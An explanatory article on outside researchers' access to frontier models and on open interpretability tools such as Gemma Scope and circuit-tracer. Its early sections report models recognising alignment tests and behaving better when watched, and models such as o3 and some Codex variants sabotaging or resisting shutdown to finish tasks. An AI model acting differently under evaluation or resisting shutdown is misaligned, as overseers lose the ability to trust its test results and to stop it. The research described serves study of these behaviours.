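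A case from Anthropic shows how much this can change a result. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction might have caused the bad behaviour by altering other concepts carried by the same direction, though Google DeepMind's team doubts this.

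Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had also raised the concern that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might reflect its awareness of being tested. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with the model. Even with more time, an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot subtract anything from the model's activations.

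Access to training data lets researchers check whether it contained the detector's test questions, in which case the model may have memorised the answers. Inspecting the data can also uncover problems that no one was looking for. Casper and colleagues point to audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse-related material missed by earlier checks.

To answer her question about future models, she also needs access to whole families of models and their earlier versions, and a year of credits for the models currently on sale is a poor substitute. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) recommends giving researchers this broader access, partly because trends across models help predict what later ones will do.

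Still, there is a reasonable case for studying outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and argues that AI is well suited to it, because an auditor can easily query a system repeatedly and see how it would behave in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved in this direction. The team used to believe that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous, but now says that both white-box and black-box methods can mislead.

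### How far outputs can go: the shutdown study

One of the team's own investigations helped change its mind. Palisade Research had reported that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged their shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This looked to many readers like a drive for self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team tried to find out why the models did this, starting with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

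The model had to solve a series of maths problems, entering a command to get each new one. The third problem came with a warning that the next use of the command would shut the model down, which would prevent it from ever submitting its answers. Gemini entered the command straight away in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The team counted anything else as non-compliance, even a quick look at the files, so Gemini didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%.

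When the team told Gemini beforehand that it must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. The researchers then read its reasoning in the remaining runs. In each one, Gemini wrote that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress. This suggested that the model had conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority.

The team tested that explanation by changing the prompt to say that the shutdown took precedence over everything else. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one, which should have provoked any survival drive. With the original instructions, it also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. The clarified prompts also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in more than 500 runs.

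The team did not examine any activations because it considered white-box methods too resource-intensive for a first attempt on a model of Gemini's size. It began with the methods that needed the fewest resources and stopped when they worked. This helps people outside the labs, who can run much the same experiment. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a replication that its author designed to fit into one week. But the explanation depended on reading the model's reasoning, and Charnock and colleagues list raw reasoning as a separate item that a company may or may not provide.

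The team reached the limit of this approach with a competitor's models. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified instructions. Google DeepMind's researchers guessed that such models might treat the shutdown script as a coding puzzle, but added in a footnote, "We can't really investigate this since the models are closed source". They could presumably still have sent Codex more prompts, so the obstacle must have been what they couldn't see as outsiders to OpenAI, even though they work at a frontier lab themselves.

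Readers also disagreed about what the Gemini result meant. One commenter argued that the model may well have reasoned that staying on would help it reach its goal, but gave more weight to following an explicit order. If so, a clearer prompt outweighs the worrying reasoning but doesn't remove it. A team member replied that Gemini needed only to notice that a shutdown would stop this particular task, and that the study was no longer evidence of a more general drive, though it didn't rule one out. Both sides expect a clear order to work, so rewording the order can't easily decide between them. Examining the model's internals might help if researchers knew what to look for.

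### Do the labs' reasons hold up?

Labs give the most access to the outside evaluators they invite to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that the publicly known voluntary audits of leading models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found some improvement, such as access to models' reasoning in certain cases, but evaluators still often had only black-box access and were given days for work that needed weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Researchers with exploratory questions can expect less than these evaluators get, since no release depends on their work.

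According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. This is a strong argument for withholding the weights, because a company can't recall a file that someone has copied, and whoever has the file can train the safeguards away. It is a much weaker argument for stopping researchers from reading activations while the model stays on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that would let outsiders run such white-box analyses without being able to copy the weights.

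Trade secrets are a harder problem, because even small disclosures can reveal proprietary details. At its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Scores for different prompts can therefore vary in only h independent directions. Someone who collects scores for enough prompts can work out h, which is part of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues cite research that extracted such details from token probabilities. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of weights and activations could let an outsider reconstruct parts of a model, and that designing a flexible and secure interface remains an open research problem. They also note that labs already run a similar risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

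Cost and staff time are also constraints. Anthropic says it has to keep a free, high-volume programme sustainable, which is easy to believe with thousands of applications a month. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards for deeper access would take up skilled employees' time. They think companies can probably manage both the security risks and the strain on staff by borrowing methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms on company premises. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, likewise recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

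Those methods suit a dozen auditors better than a thousand academics. A company can't host every doctoral student on site, and a student who signs a strict confidentiality agreement may have trouble publishing her thesis. Casper and colleagues describe another option, in which outsiders develop their tests on a mock version of the model and the company runs the finished tests on the real one. That works well for a researcher who knows what she wants to measure. But in exploratory interpretability, she often looks at one activation to decide which to look at next, and she would have to send a new request each time.

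An interface for reading activations in an older model seems the most promising compromise for this kind of work. An older model would carry less misuse risk than a new one, and its design would be worth less to competitors. Neither OpenAI's programme nor Anthropic's includes such an interface, so researchers who need activations still have to use open-weight models.

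## What is in Gemma Scope, and how do its tools work?

Anyone running an open-weight model can record its activations. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the main activation at each layer has 5,376 numbers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope relies mainly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the concepts mixed together in these numbers. SAEs are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations and often matches a concept people can name. For example, one feature in Gemma Scope 2 seems to represent online scams.

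### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. JumpReLU sets a feature's strength to zero if it is below that feature's threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. An SAE has far more features than the activation has numbers, but only a few features are active (have a strength above zero) for any one token.

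Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features: "red", with direction (1, 0), "triangle", with direction (0, 1), and "red triangle", with direction (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, suppose also that the encoder measures how far the activation points along each direction, with zero offsets and a threshold of 4 for every feature. The model processes text about a red triangle, and its activation is (3.1, 3.9).

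1. The encoder gives "red" a strength of 3.1, "triangle" 3.9, and "red triangle" 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98.
2. JumpReLU changes 3.1 and 3.9 to zero because they are below 4, so f = (0, 0, 4.98).
3. The decoder multiplies 4.98 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.99, 3.98).

The rebuilt activation is close to the original but not identical, with a squared error of about 0.02. Training tries to keep this error low while using few features, so it minimises

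‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0

where L0 is the number of active features and λ is the price of each one. With λ at 0.1, the answer above costs 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Using "red" and "triangle" together would rebuild the activation perfectly but cost 0.2, so training prefers the single feature. If λ is 0.01, the single feature costs 0.03 and the pair costs 0.02, and training prefers the pair.

No value of λ is obviously right, because a lower L0 gives a researcher fewer features to read but a less accurate copy of the activation. Gemma Scope therefore offers several SAEs for the same layer.

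### Why each feature has a threshold

Earlier SAEs used a simpler rule, ReLU, which changes negative strengths to zero and keeps every positive one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that preventing features from wrongly looking active under ReLU also weakens their correct values. Suppose the encoder gives "red" a strength of 5 when the text is about something red and 0.8 when it isn't. ReLU keeps both, so the feature looks active when it shouldn't be. Lowering the offset by 1 removes the 0.8 but also cuts the correct value from 5 to 4. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the 0.8 and keeps the 5.

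The threshold is hard to train because moving it slightly usually changes nothing for a given activation, so the slope of the loss, which training ordinarily follows, is zero. Averaged over many activations, though, the loss changes smoothly. A slightly higher threshold switches off the few features whose strengths were just above it, which removes a penalty of λ for each one but may make the rebuilt activation less accurate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the net effect from activations in which a feature's strength falls within a narrow window around the threshold.

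On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs rebuilt activations at least as accurately as two competing designs did with the same number of active features. Human raters found the features from all three designs about equally easy to interpret, so the threshold mainly improves accuracy.

### Features with holes in them

A more serious problem in the toy example is that, with λ at 0.1, training rewarded the SAE for merging "red" and "triangle", which are separate ideas. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes this as feature composition. It also describes feature splitting, in which a general feature such as "punctuation mark" splits into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks.

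A third fault, feature absorption, is probably the worst for safety work. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer activated on "Lily", because a separate Lily feature had absorbed that case. A "dishonesty" feature with a similar gap might detect false answers about history but miss every false answer about medicine.

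Simply adding features makes these faults worse, because a larger SAE has more room for narrow ones. The Matryoshka loss, named after Russian nesting dolls, addresses them by making small groups of features do the job alone. If M is a list of group sizes, the rebuilding error becomes

Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over every m in M

where x̂_m is the activation rebuilt from only the first m features. In the toy SAE, let M contain 2 and 3, so that "red" and "triangle" must also rebuild the activation without "red triangle". If only "red triangle" is active, the first group contributes nothing and its squared error is 3.1² + 3.9² = 24.82. The total cost, with λ still at 0.1, is 24.94. If "red" and "triangle" are active instead, both groups rebuild the activation perfectly and the cost is 0.2. Training now strongly prefers the two separate ideas.

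The first few features have to help rebuild activations from every kind of text in the dataset. A narrow feature among them would be useless most of the time, so they tend to be general. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption than with standard SAEs, but the rebuilt activations were slightly less accurate.

Google DeepMind used a version of this loss for Gemma Scope 2 and announced that it "resolves certain flaws" in the first suite. But the technical paper lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting as an open problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method doesn't guarantee that retraining the SAE will produce the same useful features.

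### The 2024 release

The first Gemma Scope came out in July 2024 and covered Gemma 2. At the time, most SAE research on modern language models focused on a single layer, and some of the biggest SAEs were for closed models, so outsiders couldn't build on them.

Each layer of a Gemma model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from layer to layer. Google DeepMind trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it trained them only on the residual stream, at three layers.

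The main release had more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0 values. Together they had more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. Google DeepMind's licence lets anyone reuse the SAEs if they give credit.

To test an SAE, the team replaced an activation with its rebuilt version while the model ran, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Of the kinds of text tested, the SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual dataset of European Parliament proceedings. The team suspected the multilingual result was due to the training text being mostly English. They also warned that researchers had no agreed measure of a good SAE.

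Most of these SAEs were trained on base models, which haven't yet been trained as chatbots. They also worked surprisingly well on the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model, harming its predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on that version.

### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters.

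| Tool | Layers covered | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs, standard set | Every layer, three sites | About 16,000 or 262,000 |
| SAEs, larger choice | Four layers, three sites | About 16,000 to 262,000, and 1 million for the residual stream |
| Transcoders | Every layer | About 16,000 or 262,000, with 65,000 also available at four layers |
| Crosscoders | Four layers together | About 65,000 to 1 million |
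| Cross-layer transcoders | All layers together, in the two smallest sizes | About 262,000 or 500,000 |

In the standard set, each site has SAEs with a target of either 10 or 100 active features. The 27-billion-parameter models have 62 layers, so the standard set alone contains 62 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 744 SAEs for each version. The four layers with a larger choice of SAEs are 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model.

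*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's forum post, sorts L0 values into small (10–20), medium (30–60) and large (90–150) bands. Google's instructions for the 4-billion-parameter chat model start the large band at 60 instead. Every SAE comes with a file that gives its exact setting.

To hit these targets, the team changed the penalty from the toy example. It charged the SAE for missing a chosen number of active features, L*, using

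λ × (2 / L*) × (L0 − L*)²

It also penalised features that are active too often. A strong enough penalty removed every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. Such features tend to be slightly harder to interpret.

A transcoder looks much like an SAE but does a different job. An SAE rebuilds the activation that goes into it, whereas a transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. A researcher can use an SAE to see which concepts are present at one point, and a transcoder to study how a layer turns some concepts into others. Many of the transcoders in the suite also have a skip connection:

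ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

Here ŷ is the predicted output. The term W_skip x handles any linear part of the MLP's computation, and the features describe the rest. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, she can calculate the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another. She can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others when the model answered a prompt.

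Some concepts are spread over several layers, and a tool trained on one layer may capture only part of them. A crosscoder in this suite works on four layers together, so one feature can help rebuild the residual stream at its own layer and at later ones. A cross-layer transcoder does something similar for MLP outputs across the whole model. The resources required grow quickly with the number of layers, because each layer needs a separate decoder for itself and for every later layer. A 62-layer model would need 1,953 decoders, compared with 62 for ordinary transcoders. Google DeepMind made cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models.

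Every tool in the suite also comes in a version for the chat model. Google DeepMind made these versions by training the finished base-model tools further on conversations, with prompts from two public datasets and replies from Gemma. This should make them better suited to studying behaviour that mostly appears in chat, such as refusing a request.

### What a suite costs to make

A well-equipped university group could train one SAE. Google DeepMind reported that eight TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features. It trained each SAE of that size on 8 billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, which takes roughly 24 hours at that speed.

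At that rate, the same eight chips would need about five and a half years to train the 2,000 SAEs in the first release. This is a rough estimate, since small SAEs train faster and the largest take much longer. Google DeepMind says it used over 20% as much computing as went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Storage is probably as big an obstacle. The activations for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes), and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes. The team kept them on disk because it wanted to try several settings on the same data, and rerunning the language model each time would have cost at least ten times as much. Training a single SAE at full speed also required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

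Gemma Scope 2 was much larger. Google DeepMind trained over 1 trillion parameters in total and stored about 110 petabytes of data, enough to fill 5,500 20-terabyte hard drives.

The parameter count is easy to believe from the size of one SAE. The encoder and decoder each need one number for every combination of a feature and a position in the activation, so an SAE has about

2 × activation width × number of features

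parameters. For the 27-billion model, that is 2 × 5,376 × 262,144, or about 2.8 billion. One SAE is therefore more than ten times the size of the smallest Gemma 3 model. The standard set has two SAEs of this width for the residual stream at each layer, and over 62 layers they come to about 350 billion parameters. The chat version doubles that to 700 billion, before counting any other site or model.

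Academics also have little incentive to train SAEs for every layer of a model. A doctoral student usually needs an SAE for only one layer to write a paper, and training SAEs for the other 61 would mostly benefit other people. A lab that already has the chips, storage and engineers can train the full set once for everyone.

### What a user does with it

Using the suite is far cheaper than making it. A language model needs about two bytes of memory per parameter at the usual 16-bit precision, so the hardware requirements look roughly like this:

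| Gemma 3 model | Memory for weights | Hardware that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.5 GB | A laptop |
| 1 billion | 2 GB | A laptop |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | A graphics card with 16 GB |
| 12 billion | 24 GB | A card with 40 or 48 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | A data-centre card with 80 GB |

The last column leaves room for short texts and one SAE. An SAE with 262,144 features takes up 0.7 GB for the smallest model and 5.6 GB for the largest. For the first suite, Google DeepMind found that running the SAEs and the model at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision made a negligible difference.

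Studying every layer at once takes far more memory. For the 27-billion-parameter model, 62 transcoders of that width would need about 350 GB. With 16,384 features each, they would need about 22 GB, plus a few more for the skip connections. The team suggests using the narrower transcoders when this kind of analysis takes too much compute. People without suitable hardware can browse features in a web demo on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of language models.

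Suppose the researcher with the dishonesty detector chooses the 4-billion-parameter chat model. She first has to pick a layer and an SAE. Google's instructions for that model, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, recommend the residual stream SAEs at the four selected layers, with about 65,000 or 262,000 features and a medium L0. She could start at layer 17, halfway through the model, with the 65,000-feature SAE. She can load it in a few lines of code with SAELens, a free software library.

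Next she looks for a feature that distinguishes true answers from false ones. She asks Gemma a few thousand questions that it can answer correctly, though under some prompts it gives false answers. She records the activations at layer 17, runs them through the encoder and compares how active each feature is in the two sets of answers. If each of the 65,536 features had a 1% chance of looking different by luck, about 655 would, so she has to repeat the comparison on new questions. Then she reads the texts on which the remaining features are most active, because a feature that seemed to mean "dishonesty" may turn out to mean "fiction" or "the user asked for a joke".

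Any name for a feature is a guess, but it can be checked simply. In the technical paper, Google DeepMind describes showing a language model some texts where a feature is active and some where it isn't, and asking it to explain the feature. The model then gets that explanation with a shuffled set of texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. A vague or wrong explanation should lead to poor predictions.

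So far she has only a correlation. To test whether the feature affects the model's behaviour, she can steer the model by changing the activation while it runs:

x_new = x + α × d

where d is the feature's direction, taken from the decoder, and α sets how hard she pushes. In the toy example, adding −3.1 times the "red" direction changes (3.1, 3.9) to (0, 3.9), which has no red left in it. Google DeepMind illustrates steering with a set of "pirate" features. Gemma normally replies that it has no personal preferences, but with those features active it names plundering for treasure as its favourite activity.

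If adding the direction makes Gemma give more false answers and subtracting it makes Gemma give fewer, her explanation looks much better. She should also try random directions of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can damage a model and make its answers wrong. She could train her own SAE from a different random starting point to see whether a similar feature appears. Google DeepMind has already trained such SAEs for some settings at the four selected layers, so she may only have to download one.

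Finally, she should check whether the SAE feature works better than a linear probe trained on the same activations, which is much simpler. She should compare the two on questions unlike the ones she started with. If the probe does better, she has no good reason to use the SAE feature as her detector, though features might still help her understand what the probe detects. Google DeepMind wants outsiders to make this kind of comparison. In its list of open problems, it asks for practical tasks on which researchers can measure SAEs against simple baselines, including methods that use only the model's outputs.

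### What is missing, and what else exists

Gemma Scope has no equivalent for Gemini, Google's family of commercial models. The names are easy to confuse, and InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* mistakenly describes the suite as a set of tools for "Gemini 3 models". An SAE for Gemini would be of little use to outsiders, because Google doesn't give them access to the activations it would need as input. Publishing one would also reveal the length of those activations, which is a trade secret. An SAE trained on Gemma can't be used instead, because its directions are specific to the model whose activations it was trained on.

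Google has since released Gemma 4, but in August 2026 Google DeepMind's developer documentation listed suites only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The interpretability team had already deprioritised basic research on SAEs by the time it released Gemma Scope 2. Someone outside Google has released the *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, which provides SAEs with 49,152 features for the residual stream of one small Gemma 4 model.

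The closest alternative from another company is Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), released in May for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all but one of them base versions. It covers the residual stream at every layer, with 32,000 to 128,000 features, but not the attention or MLP outputs. It does include a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only part of the network for each token and that Gemma Scope doesn't cover. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page can browse the features but not run new text through them. The *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer model, so full coverage no longer requires a big lab. But each of its SAEs was trained on only 110 million tokens, all related to coding, compared with at least 4 billion for those in the first Gemma Scope. They therefore probably miss many features that matter outside programming, including those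 a dishonesty detector would need.

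## How do the open circuit-tracing tools work, and who maintains them?

If the researcher finds a Gemma Scope feature that is active when Gemma answers dishonestly, she still doesn't know what activated it or whether it contributed to the false answer. She can use circuit tracing to investigate both questions, one prompt at a time, by drawing an attribution graph. Anthropic developed the method on its own models, and outsiders can use it on open-weight models through a free software library called circuit-tracer.

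### From a prompt to a graph

The method starts by swapping out parts of the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP layers with transcoders. The resulting copy is rough. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the copy's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the copy would probably do better on ordinary text.)

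A copy that differs from the original model half the time can't explain a particular answer, so researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model, record how far each transcoder's output is from the real MLP output, and add the difference back as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run. Attention patterns set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and normalisation factors rescale activations. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation matches the curve but may diverge from it further away.

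Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. A feature's input, before its threshold, becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, with the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here s is the source feature and t the target, a_s is the source's strength on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of s adds to t's input. For a per-layer transcoder, which covers a single layer, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) splits w into three parts:

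w(s→t) = d_sᵀ J e_t

The source adds the decoder direction d_s to the residual stream, and the target responds to the encoder direction e_t. The matrix J describes how the frozen model carries a signal from the source to the target.

For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 5 and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and a "say Austin" feature has encoder direction (0.5, 0.5). If nothing between them changes the signal, w is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the edge is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. If a "capital" feature adds 2, the token "Dallas" adds 1 and the error nodes add 0.5, the total is 7. With a threshold of 4, "say Austin" is active. Without "Texas", the total would be 3.5, and "say Austin" should switch off.

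Anthropic mainly used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to their own layer's MLP output and to every later one. The weight then adds up all those routes:

w(s→t) = Σ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The sum covers each layer ℓ from the source's layer to the one before the target's. In a per-layer graph, an idea that persists through ten layers may appear as ten similar features in a row. A cross-layer graph can show it as one feature, which is much easier to read, but the extra decoders require a lot of compute for large models.

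Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the answer. With Anthropic's default settings, pruning leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researcher groups similar features by hand and labels each group. Finally, the researcher changes some of those features while the model runs and checks whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

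### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the standard example, researchers ask a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it could rely only on a learned association between "Dallas" and "Austin".

Gemma 2 2B seems to use both an intermediate step and a shortcut. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the prompt first activated "Texas" features and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

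Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested the Texas step in *circuit-tracer*, the paper that describes the library. They traced a similar prompt about Oakland and found features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the strengths of the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original strength, all within layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%.

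Multiplying a feature by −4 does much more than switch it off, so the result shows that these features can control the answer, but it doesn't show how much Gemma normally relies on them. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, suppressed one step at a time. Gemma answered "Albany", the capital of New York, when the "Texas" features were suppressed, and "Texas" when the "capital" features were suppressed. In each case it still did the other step, which would be hard to explain if it had used only the shortcut. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof.

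Hanna and colleagues also reproduced a finding about languages. Given the start of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, Gemma used separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original strength at every step, Gemma continued the sentence in English.

### What Anthropic opened and what it kept

Part of the method came from outside Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs use essentially the same core logic as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Grants paid for Dunefsky's and Chlenski's work, and Yale University supplied the computing. The three thanked Joshua Batson, one of the leaders of Anthropic's project, for a conversation that inspired them to look at transcoders.

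Anthropic published its method on 27 March 2025, along with a companion paper that applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a frontier model at the time. The companion paper describes ten investigations into subjects such as multi-step reasoning, planning and how the model avoids making up facts. Anthropic also released the code for its interactive graph viewer and advice on training the transcoders. But when Hanna and Piotrowski began building the library, nobody had published code that computed the graphs.

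Anthropic released theirs on 29 May. The two fellows led the project with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, which built the web version.

Anthropic released the method but not Claude's weights. The library requires a model's weights and a transcoder for every MLP layer, and the ready-made transcoder sets that Hanna and colleagues list are for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Neuronpedia displays Anthropic's own graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but visitors can only explore the prompts that Anthropic chose to trace. They can't trace a new prompt or change a feature to test Anthropic's explanation. A researcher with a theory about why Claude gives a false answer can only test it on another company's model.

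The tools need surprisingly little hardware for those models, though. Neuronpedia draws a graph in a web browser within seconds, although in August 2025 it accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens. For local use, Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B, and up to 40 GB for larger models. The library keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, which helps it handle models with 14 billion parameters. Earlier open tools had stopped at 2 billion.

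### What other groups found

Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire jointly published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* in August 2025. EleutherAI had written its own open library for making the graphs, and Goodfire had built a private version. Lindsey and colleagues report that these efforts reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings. The graphs generally made sense, but they had missing pieces and some parts that nobody could interpret.

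By then, people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that they made almost 5,000 of these within about two weeks of the release. Many of the graphs were probably from people trying out a new tool, so the total is a poor measure of how much research resulted.

The findings on small models were also less striking than those on Haiku. Goodfire studied how GPT-2, a 2019 model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, and found a collection of rough rules. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, while others did so for any year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

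These groups weren't fully independent. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among its investors, and Anthropic researchers co-wrote the joint account. Still, anyone can download Gemma 2 2B and repeat the Dallas experiment, which makes the result easier to trust than a result on Claude.

The five organisations also divided up work that would have been slow for any one of them. Four teams trained and compared eleven kinds of transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but the gap wasn't dramatic, so a per-layer set is a reasonable choice for someone with a single graphics card. Skip connections, which many of Gemma Scope 2's transcoders have, made each layer's imitation more accurate without clearly improving the graphs on GPT-2, though they helped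 somewhat on a small Llama model.

The joint account acknowledges weaknesses in the method, including that each graph explains only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. A graph of one false answer might interest the researcher, but she would need many graphs to say anything about dishonesty in general.

Transcoders can also break up important structure. Other researchers have evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover that structure, and instead show what look like entries in a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of numbers. A transcoder can give the right output on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model organises its knowledge.

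Error nodes are often the most immediate obstacle, because nobody can interpret them and the graph can't show what caused them. In one of the GPT-2 tests, about 72% of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues found that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but because attention is frozen, it can't show why the model moved it there. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since added features for attention. Neuronpedia supports the team's method on one small Qwen model, according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

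Reading the graphs is also slow. Tan, Kabir and colleagues write in *Circuit Oracle* that experts need hours to get a safety-relevant insight from a graph, and they propose a system of AI agents to do it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a simpler system that groups and labels features automatically. It produced useful labels, but only on one model and a limited set of tasks, and it ignored where each feature was in the prompt and the model.

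### Who keeps it all running?

Decode Research now maintains the circuit-tracer library as well as the website. In February 2026, it announced in the version 0.4.0 notes in its *Releases* that the library was officially part of the organisation. A month earlier, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) still called it Anthropic's library in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*.

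Hanna has continued to develop it since his fellowship project. After five months without a release, the project published five versions between 8 January and 18 April 2026. The first added support for Gemma Scope 2 and let users trace any language model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, if someone has trained transcoders for that model.

Six days later, a new version fixed a mistake in that support. The library had ignored skip connections when calculating error nodes, so graphs of Gemma 3 and some graphs of Llama made the errors look larger than they were. Anyone who had drawn conclusions from those graphs would need to regenerate the graphs. Without a maintainer, the mistake could have affected other people's results for years.

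Volunteers made some of the improvements. One added a way to trace the difference between two possible answers, which could be very useful for the dishonesty project. The researcher could ask what made Gemma favor a false answer over the true one, instead of only where the false answer came from. Another volunteer helped add support for transcoders that researchers at Meta had trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Outside projects continue to build on the library. One of them, *Circuit-Diff* (2026), is a tool for comparing graphs before and after an edit to a model's knowledge.

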